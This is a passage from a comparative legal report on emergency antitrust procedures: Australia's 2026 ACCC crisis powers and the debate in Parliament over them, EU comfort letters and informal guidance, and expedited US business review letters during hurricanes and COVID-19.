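Declarations, authorisations and class exemptions can all take effect before the day they are made, but not before 1 April 2026. Because that date is fixed, the maximum backdating period grows each year. On the wording alone, an authorisation granted in 2030 could cover conduct from almost four years earlier, provided that the conduct helped with the declared crisis.

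A backdated class exemption may protect companies less than a backdated authorisation would. A class exemption is a legislative instrument, a form of law made under an Act. The Parliamentary Library points out that, under the Legislation Act 2003, an instrument that starts before it is registered cannot take away rights that people held on the day of registration. A customer who had already lost money because of an agreement might therefore still be able to sue. This restriction does not apply to authorisations, because they are not legislative instruments.

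The government defended backdating by citing similar provisions in the national emergency law and a 2020 pandemic law, and argued that it would benefit the public. The Parliamentary Library was less sure, noting that backdating could in theory disadvantage some people because the ACCC has to consider harm but does not have to rule it out.

### Publication after the crisis

Under section 92H, the ACCC can keep an emergency authorisation off its public register until seven business days after the declaration ends. If the Treasurer made a six-month declaration and extended it twice, an agreement approved in the first week could stay off the register for a year.

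Several senators misunderstood this rule. They complained that the public might have to wait seven days after a decision to hear about it, which one called "an awful long time" in a crisis. The Parliamentary Library's briefing explains that the seven days run from the end of the declaration, so the wait could be much longer.

Jo Briskey, a government member of the House, said secrecy was needed because news of urgent talks between fuel suppliers about a possible shortage would send drivers rushing to fill their tanks, causing the shortage. That is a good reason to keep some agreements secret for a time, but a weaker one for letting the ACCC withhold every authorisation until the crisis is over, including those that would alarm nobody. People outside an agreement would find it hard to challenge the ACCC's decision, or to report a company for breaking its conditions, if they did not know the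 agreement existed.

The government could not keep a class exemption secret in the same way, because companies have to read it to know whether it covers them. But its original bill stopped Parliament from disallowing one. The government argued in the explanatory memorandum that companies would not rely on an exemption that Parliament might cancel. The Greens, whose votes helped the government pass the bill, proposed an amendment to make class exemptions disallowable, and the government accepted it. Parliament still cannot disallow an individual authorisation.

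Disallowance is rare. Opposition senator Dean Smith told the Senate that only 55 of the 562 disallowance motions proposed between 2010 and 2025 had succeeded. He argued that the possibility of disallowance still makes officials more careful.

### The dispute in Parliament

The opposition mainly argued that Australia did not need the law. Senator Canavan read out figures from the ACCC's report on the pandemic, including the same-day decisions for the banks and Suncorp, and asked why a regulator that could answer within 24 hours needed new powers. Senator Sharma added that the ACCC had approved cooperation over AdBlue within a day. In the House, the independent member Helen Haines said she had seen no evidence that the ACCC faced any exceptional difficulty granting the fuel companies' request in March.

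The government replied that the existing process was too slow. Briskey said the supermarkets had waited six months for their authorisation in 2020, by which time the worst of the first crisis had passed. Senator Tim Ayres, the minister who introduced the bill, also described a wait of many months.

The opposition was right on this point. The supermarkets waited roughly six months for final authorisation, but interim authorisation had let them cooperate within three days of applying. The government had a better case on other grounds, because interim authorisation could not cover past conduct, required an application, and did not let the ACCC protect businesses across the whole economy at once. Ministers said much less about these limits than about speed.

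Ayres also told the Senate that the ACCC supported the bill and had asked for more flexibility in a crisis. In 2021, however, the ACCC had concluded that its existing system served Australia well. A committee inquiry could have let senators ask the ACCC what had changed, but the government and the Greens voted it down. After the bill became law, the ACCC (2026) welcomed the powers as a way to help businesses that urgently needed to coordinate with competitors.

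The opposition's second objection was that the law left the trigger undefined. Senator Hume called the Treasurer's power "essentially unlimited", and Canavan warned that a future Treasurer could use it for almost any reason. Government members answered that the Treasurer must find significant harm, that Parliament can disallow a declaration, and that declarations expire. These are real limits, but Haines noted that a declaration or exemption could take effect before Parliament had a chance to examine it. She added that the Treasurer could keep extending a declaration and that the powers themselves are permanent. The opposition proposed that the powers expire on 2 July 2026 unless Parliament renewed them, but the government and its allies defeated that too.

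The angriest exchanges were about backdating the bill. Farmers and independent distributors had complained to Canavan that they could not get fuel early in the crisis, even though the government said there was plenty. Canavan suspected hoarding, and asked why Parliament should excuse conduct that the ACCC might still be investigating. Senator Roberts of One Nation accused the large importers of holding back fuel to raise prices, and the government of backdating the bill "to the start of the crisis" to cover up the importers' profiteering.

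The dates do not support Roberts. The war began on 28 February and the fuel companies had stopped spot sales by 11 March, but the Act cannot protect anything done before 1 April. It also requires the ACCC to find that the conduct helped with the crisis, and withholding fuel to push up the price would not help. But the ACCC could make that finding privately and keep it off the register for months, so the opposition had some reason to worry about how anyone would check it.

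Ayres said that companies, regulators and departments had been meeting regularly since the war began, sometimes in a forum on supermarket supply chains that his department led. He argued that the government could not manage complicated supply chains without involving the companies. That explains why companies might want protection for past meetings, but not why it should begin on 1 April. According to senators, the Treasurer's office had said only that it wanted flexibility.

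The government also pointed to the second part of the bill, which raised the maximum penalty for companies that break the Oil Code of Conduct, a set of rules for fuel suppliers and retailers. The new maximum is the greatest of $10 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 10% of a year's turnover. This did not address the complaint about profiteering in March, because the code contained no civil penalties at the time, so the government still had to add some, and the higher maximum applies only to later breaches.

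In the House, the opposition offered to support the bill without an inquiry if the government removed the backdating and added an expiry date. The government refused, and the bill passed with the Greens' amendment as its only change.

### The first class exemption

The government had told the Senate that the Treasurer intended to make a declaration once the bill passed. The declaration came into force on 23 June 2026, four weeks after the Act. The government had rejected a committee inquiry as too slow, but that inquiry would have reported on 22 June, the day before the declaration took effect.

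The declaration covers the disruption that the conflicts in the Middle East have caused to global supply chains, and disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The ACCC then made its first exceptional circumstances class exemption and backdated it to 23 June, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first 'exceptional circumstances' class exemption* (2026). The exemption runs until 22 December 2026 and applies to every sector of the economy, not just fuel. It lets businesses coordinate to deal with the economic effects of the disruption. It does not cover the earlier meetings that Ayres had mentioned or the conduct that had angered Canavan and Roberts.

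The ACCC balanced this wide scope with close supervision. According to GRC Report's *ACCC Uses New Emergency Powers for First Time* (2026), companies must tell the ACCC about a meeting in advance, have an approved competition lawyer present and report the outcome. They also need the ACCC's approval before they can use any plan they agree on at the meeting.

The exemption therefore speeds up discussion more than action. With a lawyer present to keep them on topic, competitors can meet, compare their problems and draft a plan together, which would be risky under the ordinary rules. But they still have to wait for the ACCC before carrying out the plan, and the length of the wait depends on the ACCC, as it does with interim authorisation.

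The ACCC's amendment to the exemption, dated 9 September, concerns the Competition Code (Federal Register of Legislation, *Competition and Consumer (Exceptional Circumstances Class Exemption—Global Supply Chain Disruptions) Amendment*, 2026). The Code is the version of the competition rules that the states and territories apply as their own law, and it covers some businesses, such as partnerships, that the federal rules may not. The ACCC probably wanted to ensure that companies protected under the federal rules were also protected under the matching state rules.

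No extension appears to have been announced by early December 2026. For the exemption to continue past 22 December, the Treasurer would first have to extend the declaration, and the ACCC would then have to change the exemption's end date or make a new exemption. Parliament could disallow either step.

The ACCC may also have granted individual authorisations under the same declaration, but they might not yet appear on the register because of the rule on delayed publication. If the declaration ends on time, the ACCC will have to publish any such authorisations by early January 2027. If the Treasurer extends the declaration, publication could be delayed until April.

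## European Commission comfort letters

The European Commission had no equivalent of Australia's interim authorisation when the pandemic began. It had stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, under Regulation 1/2003, to concentrate on the most serious offences. In early 2020, hospitals across Europe began running short of medicines for COVID-19 patients. Drug makers wanted to plan production together but were unsure whether the law allowed it, and several companies and trade associations asked the Commission for guidance. On 8 April 2020, the Commission announced that it would, as an exception, resume giving written answers, in what it called comfort letters.

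The Commission was less accommodating during the financial crisis that began in 2008. According to Monti (2020), it had no sympathy for troubled companies that restricted competition, and Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, spoke of the need for "tough love". But companies in a recession usually want to agree to produce less or charge more, whereas in April 2020 hospitals needed the drug makers to produce more.

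### The Temporary Framework

The European Commission's communication *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020) sets out the rules for the new letters. The rules applied to cooperation to address shortages of essential products and services during the COVID-19 outbreak, above all medicines and medical equipment.

The Commission saw no problem with some forms of cooperation, as long as no company received a competitor's individual figures. Manufacturers could ask a trade association, an independent adviser or a public body to add up their production figures, predict demand in each country and identify any shortfall. The association could then ask each manufacturer separately whether it could supply part of it.

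In a severe shortage, competitors might also have to share information about their sales and stocks and agree on which factory would make which medicine. The Commission acknowledged that this would normally be a problem under EU law, but said it would accept it on three conditions. The cooperation had to be designed to increase output, and objectively necessary for doing so in the most efficient way, to address or avoid a shortage. It had to be temporary, and it could not go beyond what was strictly necessary. Companies also had to document everything they exchanged or agreed and show the Commission their records on request.

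The Commission hedged on what companies would gain by meeting these conditions. It said their cooperation would either be unproblematic under EU law or, because of the emergency, not be an enforcement priority. The second assurance covered only enforcement, since a low-priority agreement may still be illegal.

Encouragement or coordination by a public authority counted in companies' favour. The Commission said that temporary cooperation "is allowed" if authorities make an "imperative request" for it in an urgent situation. This was the firmest promise in the framework, although a Commission communication cannot change Article 101, which is part of a treaty.

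The condition about output ruled out most agreements to restrict the supply of a product. The Commission accepted that factories switching to urgently needed medicines might make less of something else, but the companies still had to be trying to relieve a shortage. It also gave limiting production to the detriment of consumers as an example of conduct it would punish. The ACCC was more flexible, as its decisions on 7-Eleven and Rex show.

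### From an email to a letter

A company or trade association first wrote to a dedicated email address at the Directorate-General for Competition, the Commission department that enforces competition law, about a plan to cooperate with competitors. The plan had to be specific, concern more than a purely national market, and need to start quickly. Officials could give informal guidance. If companies needed more certainty, the department could issue a comfort letter "exceptionally and at its own discretion".

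The framework set no fee, required no particular form, gave the Commission no deadline and gave no one a right to an answer. A company that failed to get a letter could still go ahead on its own assessment, but it would know that the Commission had heard about the plan and chosen not to endorse it.

### The letter to the medicine makers

Medicines for Europe, an association of pharmaceutical manufacturers, sent its submission on 6 April 2020. The European Commission replied on 8 April, the day it adopted the framework. Its three-page *Comfort letter* (2020) covered the association's members and any other manufacturer that joined them.

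Medicines for intensive care were in short supply. Patients on ventilators need large amounts of sedatives, muscle relaxants and strong painkillers, along with antibiotics and drugs that raise blood pressure. Demand had surged simultaneously across Europe, and nobody knew where the virus would spread next. Hospitals and distributors might therefore order far too little, or far too much as a precaution, leaving others without.

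Manufacturers acting separately could easily have made shortages worse. If three of them had seen orders for the same sedative rising, each might have switched a production line to it, leaving Europe with plenty of the sedative but too little of the muscle relaxant that doctors use alongside it. The Commission let the companies build a shared model of demand, identify spare capacity and existing stocks, and decide together which site should switch to which medicine. They could also supply one another with active ingredients, reallocate production and stock as the pandemic developed, and possibly coordinate distribution.

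In return, the association accepted four safeguards:

- Any pharmaceutical manufacturer that wanted to take part could do so.
- The participants would keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of any agreement they made.
- They would exchange only the confidential information they could not do without. The association or an outside company would collect the data and pass it on only as combined totals, and the Commission would provide a controlled forum for any sensitive discussion that proved necessary.
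- The cooperation would end once the risk of shortages had passed, including the risk from a second wave. The Commission could tell the association when that point had come.

The letter did not cover discussions of prices. The manufacturers also had to refrain from raising their prices by more than their costs justified, so the Commission's conditions applied to each company's own pricing as well as to their cooperation. The Commission warned them not to use the crisis as a "cover" for other collusion.

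The Commission took two days, which matches the ACCC's median during the pandemic, but it was involved before the association formally submitted its plans. Its health department had asked the manufacturers to discuss this cooperation, and on 2 April two commissioners had written to the industry, calling on companies to raise production and work together. The association had also explained its plans to officials beforehand, so the work took longer than two days. The health department would go on to steer the discussions that the competition department was approving.

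The Commission had drafted the general rules with plans like this one in mind. In the framework, it described the requests it had received about hospital medicines as a useful example of the cooperation that might be needed, and parts of that description closely match the letter. The case therefore shows that the Commission could approve something it wanted within two days, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly companies could have got an answer about an idea of their own.

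Before signing the letter, the Commission consulted the national competition authorities, which also enforce Article 101. The letter mentions the consultation but not the authorities' replies. The Commission was probably able to consult every authority in the EU within two days only because they were already in regular contact about the pandemic. The month before, they had issued a joint statement with the Commission on how they would apply the competition rules.

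### The vaccine event

The Commission issued one more letter under the framework, almost a year later. By March 2021, the EU had approved several vaccines but manufacturers could not make them quickly enough. The Commission arranged an online event on 29 and 31 March to introduce vaccine developers to companies that had spare factories or raw materials. More than 300 companies expressed interest. They would hold private 20-minute video meetings that no one else, including the organisers, could listen to.

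Most of these companies were potential suppliers and customers, but some were direct competitors, and putting competitors in unmonitored private meetings carries an obvious risk. The two firms running the event for the Commission contacted its competition department on Friday 19 March. The Commission replied with its *Comfort letter* (2021) the following Thursday, four days before the event. Bristows' *Will a new EU Commission comfort letter help address vaccine shortages?* highlighted the speed of the reply.

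This letter allowed much less than the one to the medicine makers. Direct competitors could not share confidential information about competing products, including prices, costs, customers and expansion plans, and had to keep a record of the topics they discussed. If two competitors thought they needed to exchange such information to increase vaccine production, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand. The organisers had to record which companies met. The letter covered the introductions but not any resulting deal, so a vaccine developer that found a factory at the event still had to work out for itself whether its contract with the factory's owner was legal.

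The 24-hour rule is the closest the Commission came to offering an answer within a day. But the Commission did not promise to reply in that time, and the rule applied only to people attending its own event.

### Two letters in thirty months

The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022 because it considered that the exceptional circumstances had passed. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust Informal Guidance Notice*, which reproduces the announcement, mentions only the two letters described above. The ACCC granted final authorisation to 28 pandemic applications over a shorter period and in a far smaller economy.

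The comparison makes the Commission look less active than it was. Australian companies needed formal permission for anything that might amount to a cartel, while European companies could decide for themselves that their plan met the framework's conditions, get informal guidance, or go to a national authority if the plan concerned one country. The announcement did not include the number of requests that the Commission answered informally or turned down, so the small number of letters could mean that companies rarely needed them or that the Commission rarely agreed to write them.

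Both published letters concerned projects that the Commission had requested or organised. Hausfeld's *The European Commission's comfort letters* highlights the Commission's role in the medicines case. No company is known to have obtained a COVID-19 comfort letter for a plan that the Commission had no part in.

### The 2022 notice on informal guidance

When the Commission withdrew the framework, it pointed companies to a permanent procedure that it had revised the same day. The procedure had allowed it to give informal written guidance on new legal questions since 2004, but the criteria were so strict that it never did. *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table if Any* (2022), a post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, called the old guidance letters an "all-loss, no-gain" prospect for companies, which had to satisfy several criteria to obtain a letter with no binding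 effect.

The *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) allows companies to ask the European Commission for a guidance letter, which serves the same purpose as a comfort letter. The Commission will consider writing one only if their plan raises a legal question on which existing law and guidance are not clear enough, and a public answer would be useful. It can take into account the economic importance of the products, the size of the investment and whether the plan serves the Commission's priorities or the EU's interests. It does not answer hypothetical questions, and it normally does not answer questions similar to those in a case before the EU's courts.

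Unlike the framework, the notice does not require a plan to increase output, so companies that wanted to withhold a product for the public good could ask the Commission for guidance. They would still have to persuade the Commission that their agreement did not restrict competition or that it met the four conditions of Article 101's exception, which include giving consumers a fair share of the benefit.

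The Commission says the procedure is also meant for emergencies, but the procedure includes little to make it fast. Applicants must supply full information, relevant documents and their own legal analysis, and explain why the question is new. The Commission then uses its "best efforts" to tell them within a reasonable time what it intends to do, and it may decide to take no action. Applicants can discuss the request with officials in confidence beforehand, as the medicine makers did.

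The requirement that a question be new is also poorly suited to emergencies. If the two saline wholesalers had a plan that closely resembled the one the Commission approved in 2020, the Commission could tell them it had already explained the law. They would then have to rely on a letter written to someone else about different facts.

Asking for a comfort letter can also be risky. If a company withdraws its request, the Commission keeps the information and can use it to start an investigation. It can also open proceedings against an applicant while the request is pending. A company with a doubtful plan may prefer to pay for private legal advice, which does not alert the regulator.

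The Commission took almost three years to issue a letter under the notice. De Brauw (2025) suggests that companies had not been submitting plans, at least for sustainability projects. On 9 July 2025 the Commission issued two letters, both in the transport sector, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025).

Informal guidance from the European Commission allowed port operators to buy electric container-handling equipment jointly and agree on minimum technical specifications for it. The operators had to limit how much of their demand they pooled, restrict the information they shared, and leave each operator free to buy separately. The guidance lasts for five years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance on a Sustainability Agreement*.

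The other letter concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate together for licences to standard essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet a technical standard. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial group Thyssenkrupp had asked for guidance in December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies rules for licencing negotiation groups*. They waited about seven months for it.

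| Letter | Request or first contact | Date of letter | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medicines | 6 April 2020 | 8 April 2020 | 2 days |
| Vaccine event | 19 March 2021 | 25 March 2021 | 6 days |
| Carmakers' patent licences | December 2024 | 9 July 2025 | About 7 months |
| Port equipment | Unclear | 9 July 2025 | Unclear |

The Commission appears to have issued no further letter by early December 2026. The carmakers were in no hurry, so their seven-month wait does not show how long the Commission would take in an emergency. But no company has yet used the notice in an emergency, and the only known waiting time under it is closer to that of an ordinary American business review than to the two days of April 2020.

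### No urgent procedure for the 2026 energy crisis

The war in the Middle East in 2026 gave the European Commission an obvious occasion to revive its COVID-19 procedure. According to *AccelerateEU* (2026), the Commission's crisis plan of 22 April, Europe imports about 40% of its jet fuel, and roughly half of those imports pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The Commission promised to work with governments, fuel suppliers, airports and airlines to find other sources of jet fuel and improve its distribution across Europe. It also promised temporary rules on state aid, meaning government financial help to companies.

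The European Commission's *Middle East Crisis Temporary State Aid Framework* (2026) set out those rules within weeks. It lets governments subsidise businesses under strain but does not cover agreements between competitors. The Commission does not appear to have created an urgent procedure for such agreements, although the same war led Australia to pass a new law.

In April, the Commission saw no immediate threat to Europe's energy supply, which may explain why it did less. It also planned to coordinate the release of oil stocks itself, through existing groups of officials, which leaves less for companies to arrange among themselves. Still, fuel suppliers that wanted to share out deliveries that spring would have had to rely on their own lawyers' advice or apply under the 2022 notice, whereas Australian suppliers had received permission two days after applying.

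After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Commission and the national authorities issued a joint statement as the European Competition Network, accepting that companies might need to cooperate to obtain scarce products and distribute them fairly. The Czech Office for the Protection of Competition's *Joint statement by the European Competition Network* adds that companies with doubts could consult the Commission or a national authority. The statement gave companies some idea of what the authorities would tolerate but did not approve any specific plan.

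Faster approvals also do not seem to be a priority. The Commission began revising Regulation 1/2003 in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) lists quicker investigations and better cooperation with national authorities among the aims. The Commission also wants to improve its power to impose interim measures, but it can use that power only to stop harmful conduct quickly, not to permit useful conduct.

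### What a comfort letter is worth in court

In *Lancôme v Etos* (1980), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered an earlier generation of comfort letters. At the time, the Commission received more notifications than it could formally decide, and it closed many files with a short letter in which it said that it saw no reason to act. Lancôme, the perfume maker, had one of these letters about its network of approved shops. In a dispute with Lancôme in the Dutch courts, Etos, a chain that sold its products without approval, argued that the network broke competition law. The Court of Justice held that the letter did not bind national courts, which could take the Commission's opinion into account but reach a different conclusion on the evidence before them.

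The position is much the same today. The European Commission states in the 2022 notice that guidance letters do not bind national courts or national competition authorities, which may take account of them "as they see fit". The letters create no rights. If anything, companies are more exposed than Lancôme was, because national courts can now decide whether an agreement meets all the conditions of Article 101's exception. Before 2004, only the Commission could grant an exemption under the treaty.

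A comfort letter does not stop private claimants from suing. A hospital that believed the medicine makers' cooperation had raised the price of a sedative, for example, could sue them in a national court. The companies would produce the Commission's letter in their defence, and the judge might well find it persuasive on whether planning production together was justified. But the letter would not help them if the hospital proved that they had also discussed prices, or that the association had given the Commission a misleading account of the shortage. If the court found a breach, the agreement would be void and the companies would have to compensate the hospital.

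The Commission is not firmly bound by its own letters either. Under the 2022 notice, it can reopen the matter if the facts, the market, the case law or its own policy changes, or if a complaint reveals something new. It can also modify or revoke a letter when the public interest requires it. It will not, "in principle", fine applicants for acting in good faith reliance on a letter, provided that their information was accurate and the facts have not materially changed. The Commission made no express promise about fines in either COVID-19 letter, though it would have had difficulty punishing companies for cooperation it had asked for and supervised.

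In theory, the Commission could have given the medicine makers a formal decision, which is stronger than a comfort letter. Regulation 1/2003 lets it decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. This power is reserved for exceptional cases, and the Commission appears never to have used it, according to Noerr's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance*. A pandemic would seem to qualify, but a formal decision would have taken longer than two days.

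### Why companies wanted the letters anyway

Companies seek comfort letters mainly because of the risk of fines. In April 2025, while a request from BMW and others was pending, the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association about €458 million over a cartel on the recycling of old vehicles. Companies in that industry had good reason to want the Commission's view in writing before they negotiated together.

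Companies cannot get the same reassurance elsewhere. In *Schenker*, a 2013 case about freight companies in Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company that breaks Article 101 can be fined even if its lawyer or a national competition authority had told it that its conduct was legal. An assurance from the Commission carries more weight because the Commission leads the enforcement of Article 101 and can decide how it applies across the EU.

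The letters also made it less likely that anyone else would take legal action. The Commission had consulted the national authorities before sending either COVID-19 letter, so an authority that later brought a case would have been challenging a plan it had been given a chance to oppose. Private claimants also had less reason to bring a doubtful case than in the United States, because they could not win triple damages.

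The medicine makers also benefited from the Commission's involvement in the project. Its officials provided the forum for sensitive discussions and received copies of any agreements, so they could object before a mistake became an offence. The saline wholesalers could take most of the same precautions on Monday night by keeping minutes, not discussing prices and sharing as little as possible. These would help them in any later case, but the wholesalers would still need to persuade an official in Brussels or in their own country to get involved.

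## Expedited review letters from the US antitrust agencies

American companies can also get a written opinion on a plan to cooperate, and during the pandemic some received one within a week. The Department of Justice issues business review letters, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. In both, as in a European comfort letter, the agency states its intentions or views but does not change what the law forbids.

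### The ordinary letters

The business review grew out of a practice called the "railroad release", in which the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice agreed not to start criminal antitrust proceedings. The Division later did something similar for mergers, and then for business conduct in general. The Department has no authority to give private companies advisory opinions, so it states only its own intentions in a business review letter.

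The FTC can go a little further and give its view of the law. Under its rules (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the Commission or its staff will respond to a request "if practicable", using the material the company supplies and any other available information. The Commission can reconsider its advice at any time and revoke it if the public interest requires. It then notifies the company, which can stop the conduct in question. Parisi (2025), in *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*, argues that the FTC could make much more use of these opinions by changing its procedure and widening their scope.

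Both agencies generally take several months to respond after they receive all the information they need. Neither an FTC opinion nor a business review letter binds courts, states or private claimants.

### Five business days, then seven calendar days

The agencies first offered faster review letters to help the victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. On 27 September 2005, about four weeks after Katrina and three days after Rita, they promised to answer requests about relief and rebuilding within five business days, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Announce Expedited Antitrust Procedure and Guidance* (2005).

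The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission revived expedited review for COVID-19 on 24 March 2020, eleven days after the President declared a national emergency. Their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* set a target of seven calendar days for answering requests that concerned public health and safety. The agencies promised to answer other pandemic-related requests quickly but set no specific target for them.

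Companies applied to the Department by email and had to provide much less information than it normally wants for a joint venture. They had to explain how the plan related to COVID-19 and describe its purpose, participants, products, duration and area. They also had to supply any contracts, name the main customers they expected, and share what they knew about other suppliers. The Department could take further information by telephone.

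The Department's answer lasted for one year. Companies that needed longer could use the same procedure to ask the Department to repeat it.

The expedited review period was five business days in 2005 and seven calendar days in 2020. These are usually the same length of time, but they started at different points. In 2005, companies could send "whatever information and documents" they could reasonably provide, and the five days began when the request arrived, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *DOJ Business Reviews and FTC Staff Advisory Opinion Letters*. In 2020, the seven days began once the agencies had everything they needed, so an official with doubts about a plan could delay the start by asking another question.

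### The medical supply distributors

On 30 March 2020, five large distributors of medical supplies (McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein) asked the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. They wanted to work together to bring more masks, gowns, gloves and medicines into the country and get them to the places that needed them most. Their application, McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020), is five pages long. Makan Delrahim, who headed the Division, replied five days later, on Saturday 4 April.

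The distributors had already begun working together when they applied, after the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Health and Human Services asked for their help. The day before they applied, the first plane in a White House airlift had landed in New York from China with nearly 2 million masks and gowns and more than 10 million gloves. The Department of Justice does not normally review conduct that is already under way, but Delrahim made an exception because of the emergency. His lawyers were regularly attending the meetings, so he did not have to rely entirely on the companies' account.

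In *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (2020), Delrahim's reasoning depended on how closely the government controlled the work. Courts have extended the government's immunity from antitrust law to companies when a federal agreement or a clear federal policy compels them to act and a federal agency supervises them. Delrahim thought that sending supplies to hotspots FEMA had chosen would qualify. He was also satisfied with work that FEMA requested, such as finding new suppliers, because the benefits outweighed any likely harm.

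The distributors would sometimes have to talk without an official on the call. Delrahim's letter covered those conversations if they were necessary to carry out FEMA's directions and the companies kept their promises. The companies promised not to use the cooperation to raise prices or reduce output or quality. They also promised to make all reasonable efforts to give sensitive information only to the agency that asked for it, not to each other. When the shortages ended, they would formally dissolve the arrangement, notify the Department, and work out with it how to restrict access to any sensitive material.

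The saline wholesalers could not easily promise to keep their stock figures from each other, because their plan depends on each knowing what the other has. They would need an agency to act as an intermediary, as FEMA did, by collecting the figures and deciding which hospital gets what.

A sixth distributor, AmerisourceBergen, was working on the same effort but had not joined the request, so it needed its own letter. John Chou, its chief legal officer, applied on 14 April. *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (Chou, 2020) offered the same safeguards in nearly the same words. Delrahim replied on 20 April.

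AmerisourceBergen's tasks included delivering hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying on COVID-19 patients, from the government's emergency stockpile. Officials told the company how much it would receive and where to send it, but not what they had asked of its competitors. Nobody paid for the drug or its delivery. The company had no written contract yet, but *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (Delrahim, 2020) treats it as enough that federal agencies were directing the work under a defined programme.

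AmerisourceBergen waited six days for an answer about a plan that the Department of Justice had already largely approved. By contrast, an Australian authorisation can cover companies that join later, which helps when nobody knows at the start who will need to take part.

### The pork producers

The third request concerned the killing of hogs. COVID-19 outbreaks had closed meat plants, and by 29 April about 44% of the country's pork-processing capacity was idle. Farmers could not keep their hogs until the plants reopened, because the animals would outgrow the equipment, which does not fit hogs heavier than about 330 pounds. The National Pork Producers Council's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020) estimated that farmers would have to kill roughly 700,000 hogs a week.

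The council, which represents hog farmers, wanted to help the Department of Agriculture organise the killing and disposal. It also wanted to advise farmers on humane methods, equipment and the relevant laws. It applied on 8 May, and Delrahim replied on 15 May.

An agreement to kill saleable hogs would be a textbook output restriction. The council argued that the hogs in question were already unsaleable, so destroying them did not reduce supply, and that without coordination, farmers might kill too many. It also promised that each farmer would decide alone whether to kill any.

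*National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (Delrahim, 2020) stressed that each producer would decide how many hogs to destroy, although officials would tell farmers where to take them. Delrahim added that the Department would have "serious concerns" if meat processors or others in the industry coordinated in a way that helped them restrict output. He gave no opinion on whether the plan complied with the Packers and Stockyards Act, a separate law on the meat trade.

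The letter is a poor precedent for an agreement to hold back a product, because the Department let competitors coordinate how they disposed of something they couldn't sell and left each of them to decide the quantity.

### The antibody manufacturers

Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK applied on 15 July. They were separately developing monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. Few factories in the world can make them on a large scale. Preparing a factory for a particular antibody can take several months, and companies usually wait for good trial results before starting. The six companies wanted to compare factories, spare capacity and raw materials in advance, so that whichever treatment worked could go into production sooner.

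No single company could have met the likely demand. One estimate put the minimum demand at more than 25 million doses, nearly half the number of doses of all antibody treatments sold in the United States in a year.

Competitors who know each other's capacity can find it easier to limit supply together. In *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (Delrahim, 2020), Delrahim accepted an exchange of capacity information because each company would first decide for itself how much capacity it could spare for COVID-19, and would share only that figure. The companies would not discuss prices, production costs or research plans, or decide together which customers to serve. He said he would be concerned if they jointly moved capacity away from treatments for other diseases to reduce output or raise prices.

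Delrahim replied on 23 July. The World Law Group (2020) pointed out that this plan, unlike those of the medical distributors, did not involve collaborating directly with the government. The companies had been talking to the health department about demand, but no agency was directing them. Of the 2020 letters, this one is the best evidence that companies could get a fast answer about a plan they had devised themselves.

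### How fast the letters were

| Applicants | Request | Answer | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supply distributors | 30 March 2020 | 4 April 2020 | 5 |
| AmerisourceBergen | 14 April 2020 | 20 April 2020 | 6 |
| Pork producers | 8 May 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 7 |
| Antibody manufacturers | 15 July 2020 | 23 July 2020 | 8 |

The expedited letters took six and a half days on average, compared with 127 for ordinary letters in the previous decade. The antibody manufacturers waited a day longer than the target if the count starts with their request on 15 July. But the Department of Justice's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* says its staff met the target every time, which is possible if the department was still waiting for information on that date. A footnote in the pork letter dates the pork request 3 May, which would make the wait twelve days, but the request itself is dated 8 May.

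The Department of Justice issued two more expedited letters. One went to the ecoHair Braiders Association, a membership group for beauty salons. The other, which the Department counted as the sixth, went in early 2021 to four companies that were helping a federal research agency set quality standards for collecting blood plasma from recovered patients. The Department thought this work was likely to produce better treatments.

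These waiting times leave out the days before the expedited procedure existed. The medical distributors received their letter 22 days after the declaration of a national emergency, and for the first 11 of those days they could have made only an ordinary request. They and the antibody manufacturers had started some of their cooperation before the Department answered, so the wait exposed them to legal risk more than it delayed them.

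### General statements after hurricanes

The agencies can avoid individual reviews by publishing a general statement about the kinds of cooperation they are likely to accept. In 2005 they did this while also offering letters. In the statement on its website, the Department of Justice (2006) assured companies that joint efforts to help communities recover "should not generally raise concern under the antitrust laws".

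After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued a two-page statement, *Antitrust Guidance*, but offered no expedited letters. The guidance gave examples of acceptable cooperation, such as hospitals temporarily combining resources or firms combining their distribution networks to reach customers sooner. The agencies promised to consider how the storms had changed the market. They published similar guidance after Hurricane Ida in 2021, according to Global Compliance News' *United States agencies issue antitrust enforcement statement on post hurricane relief efforts* (2021).

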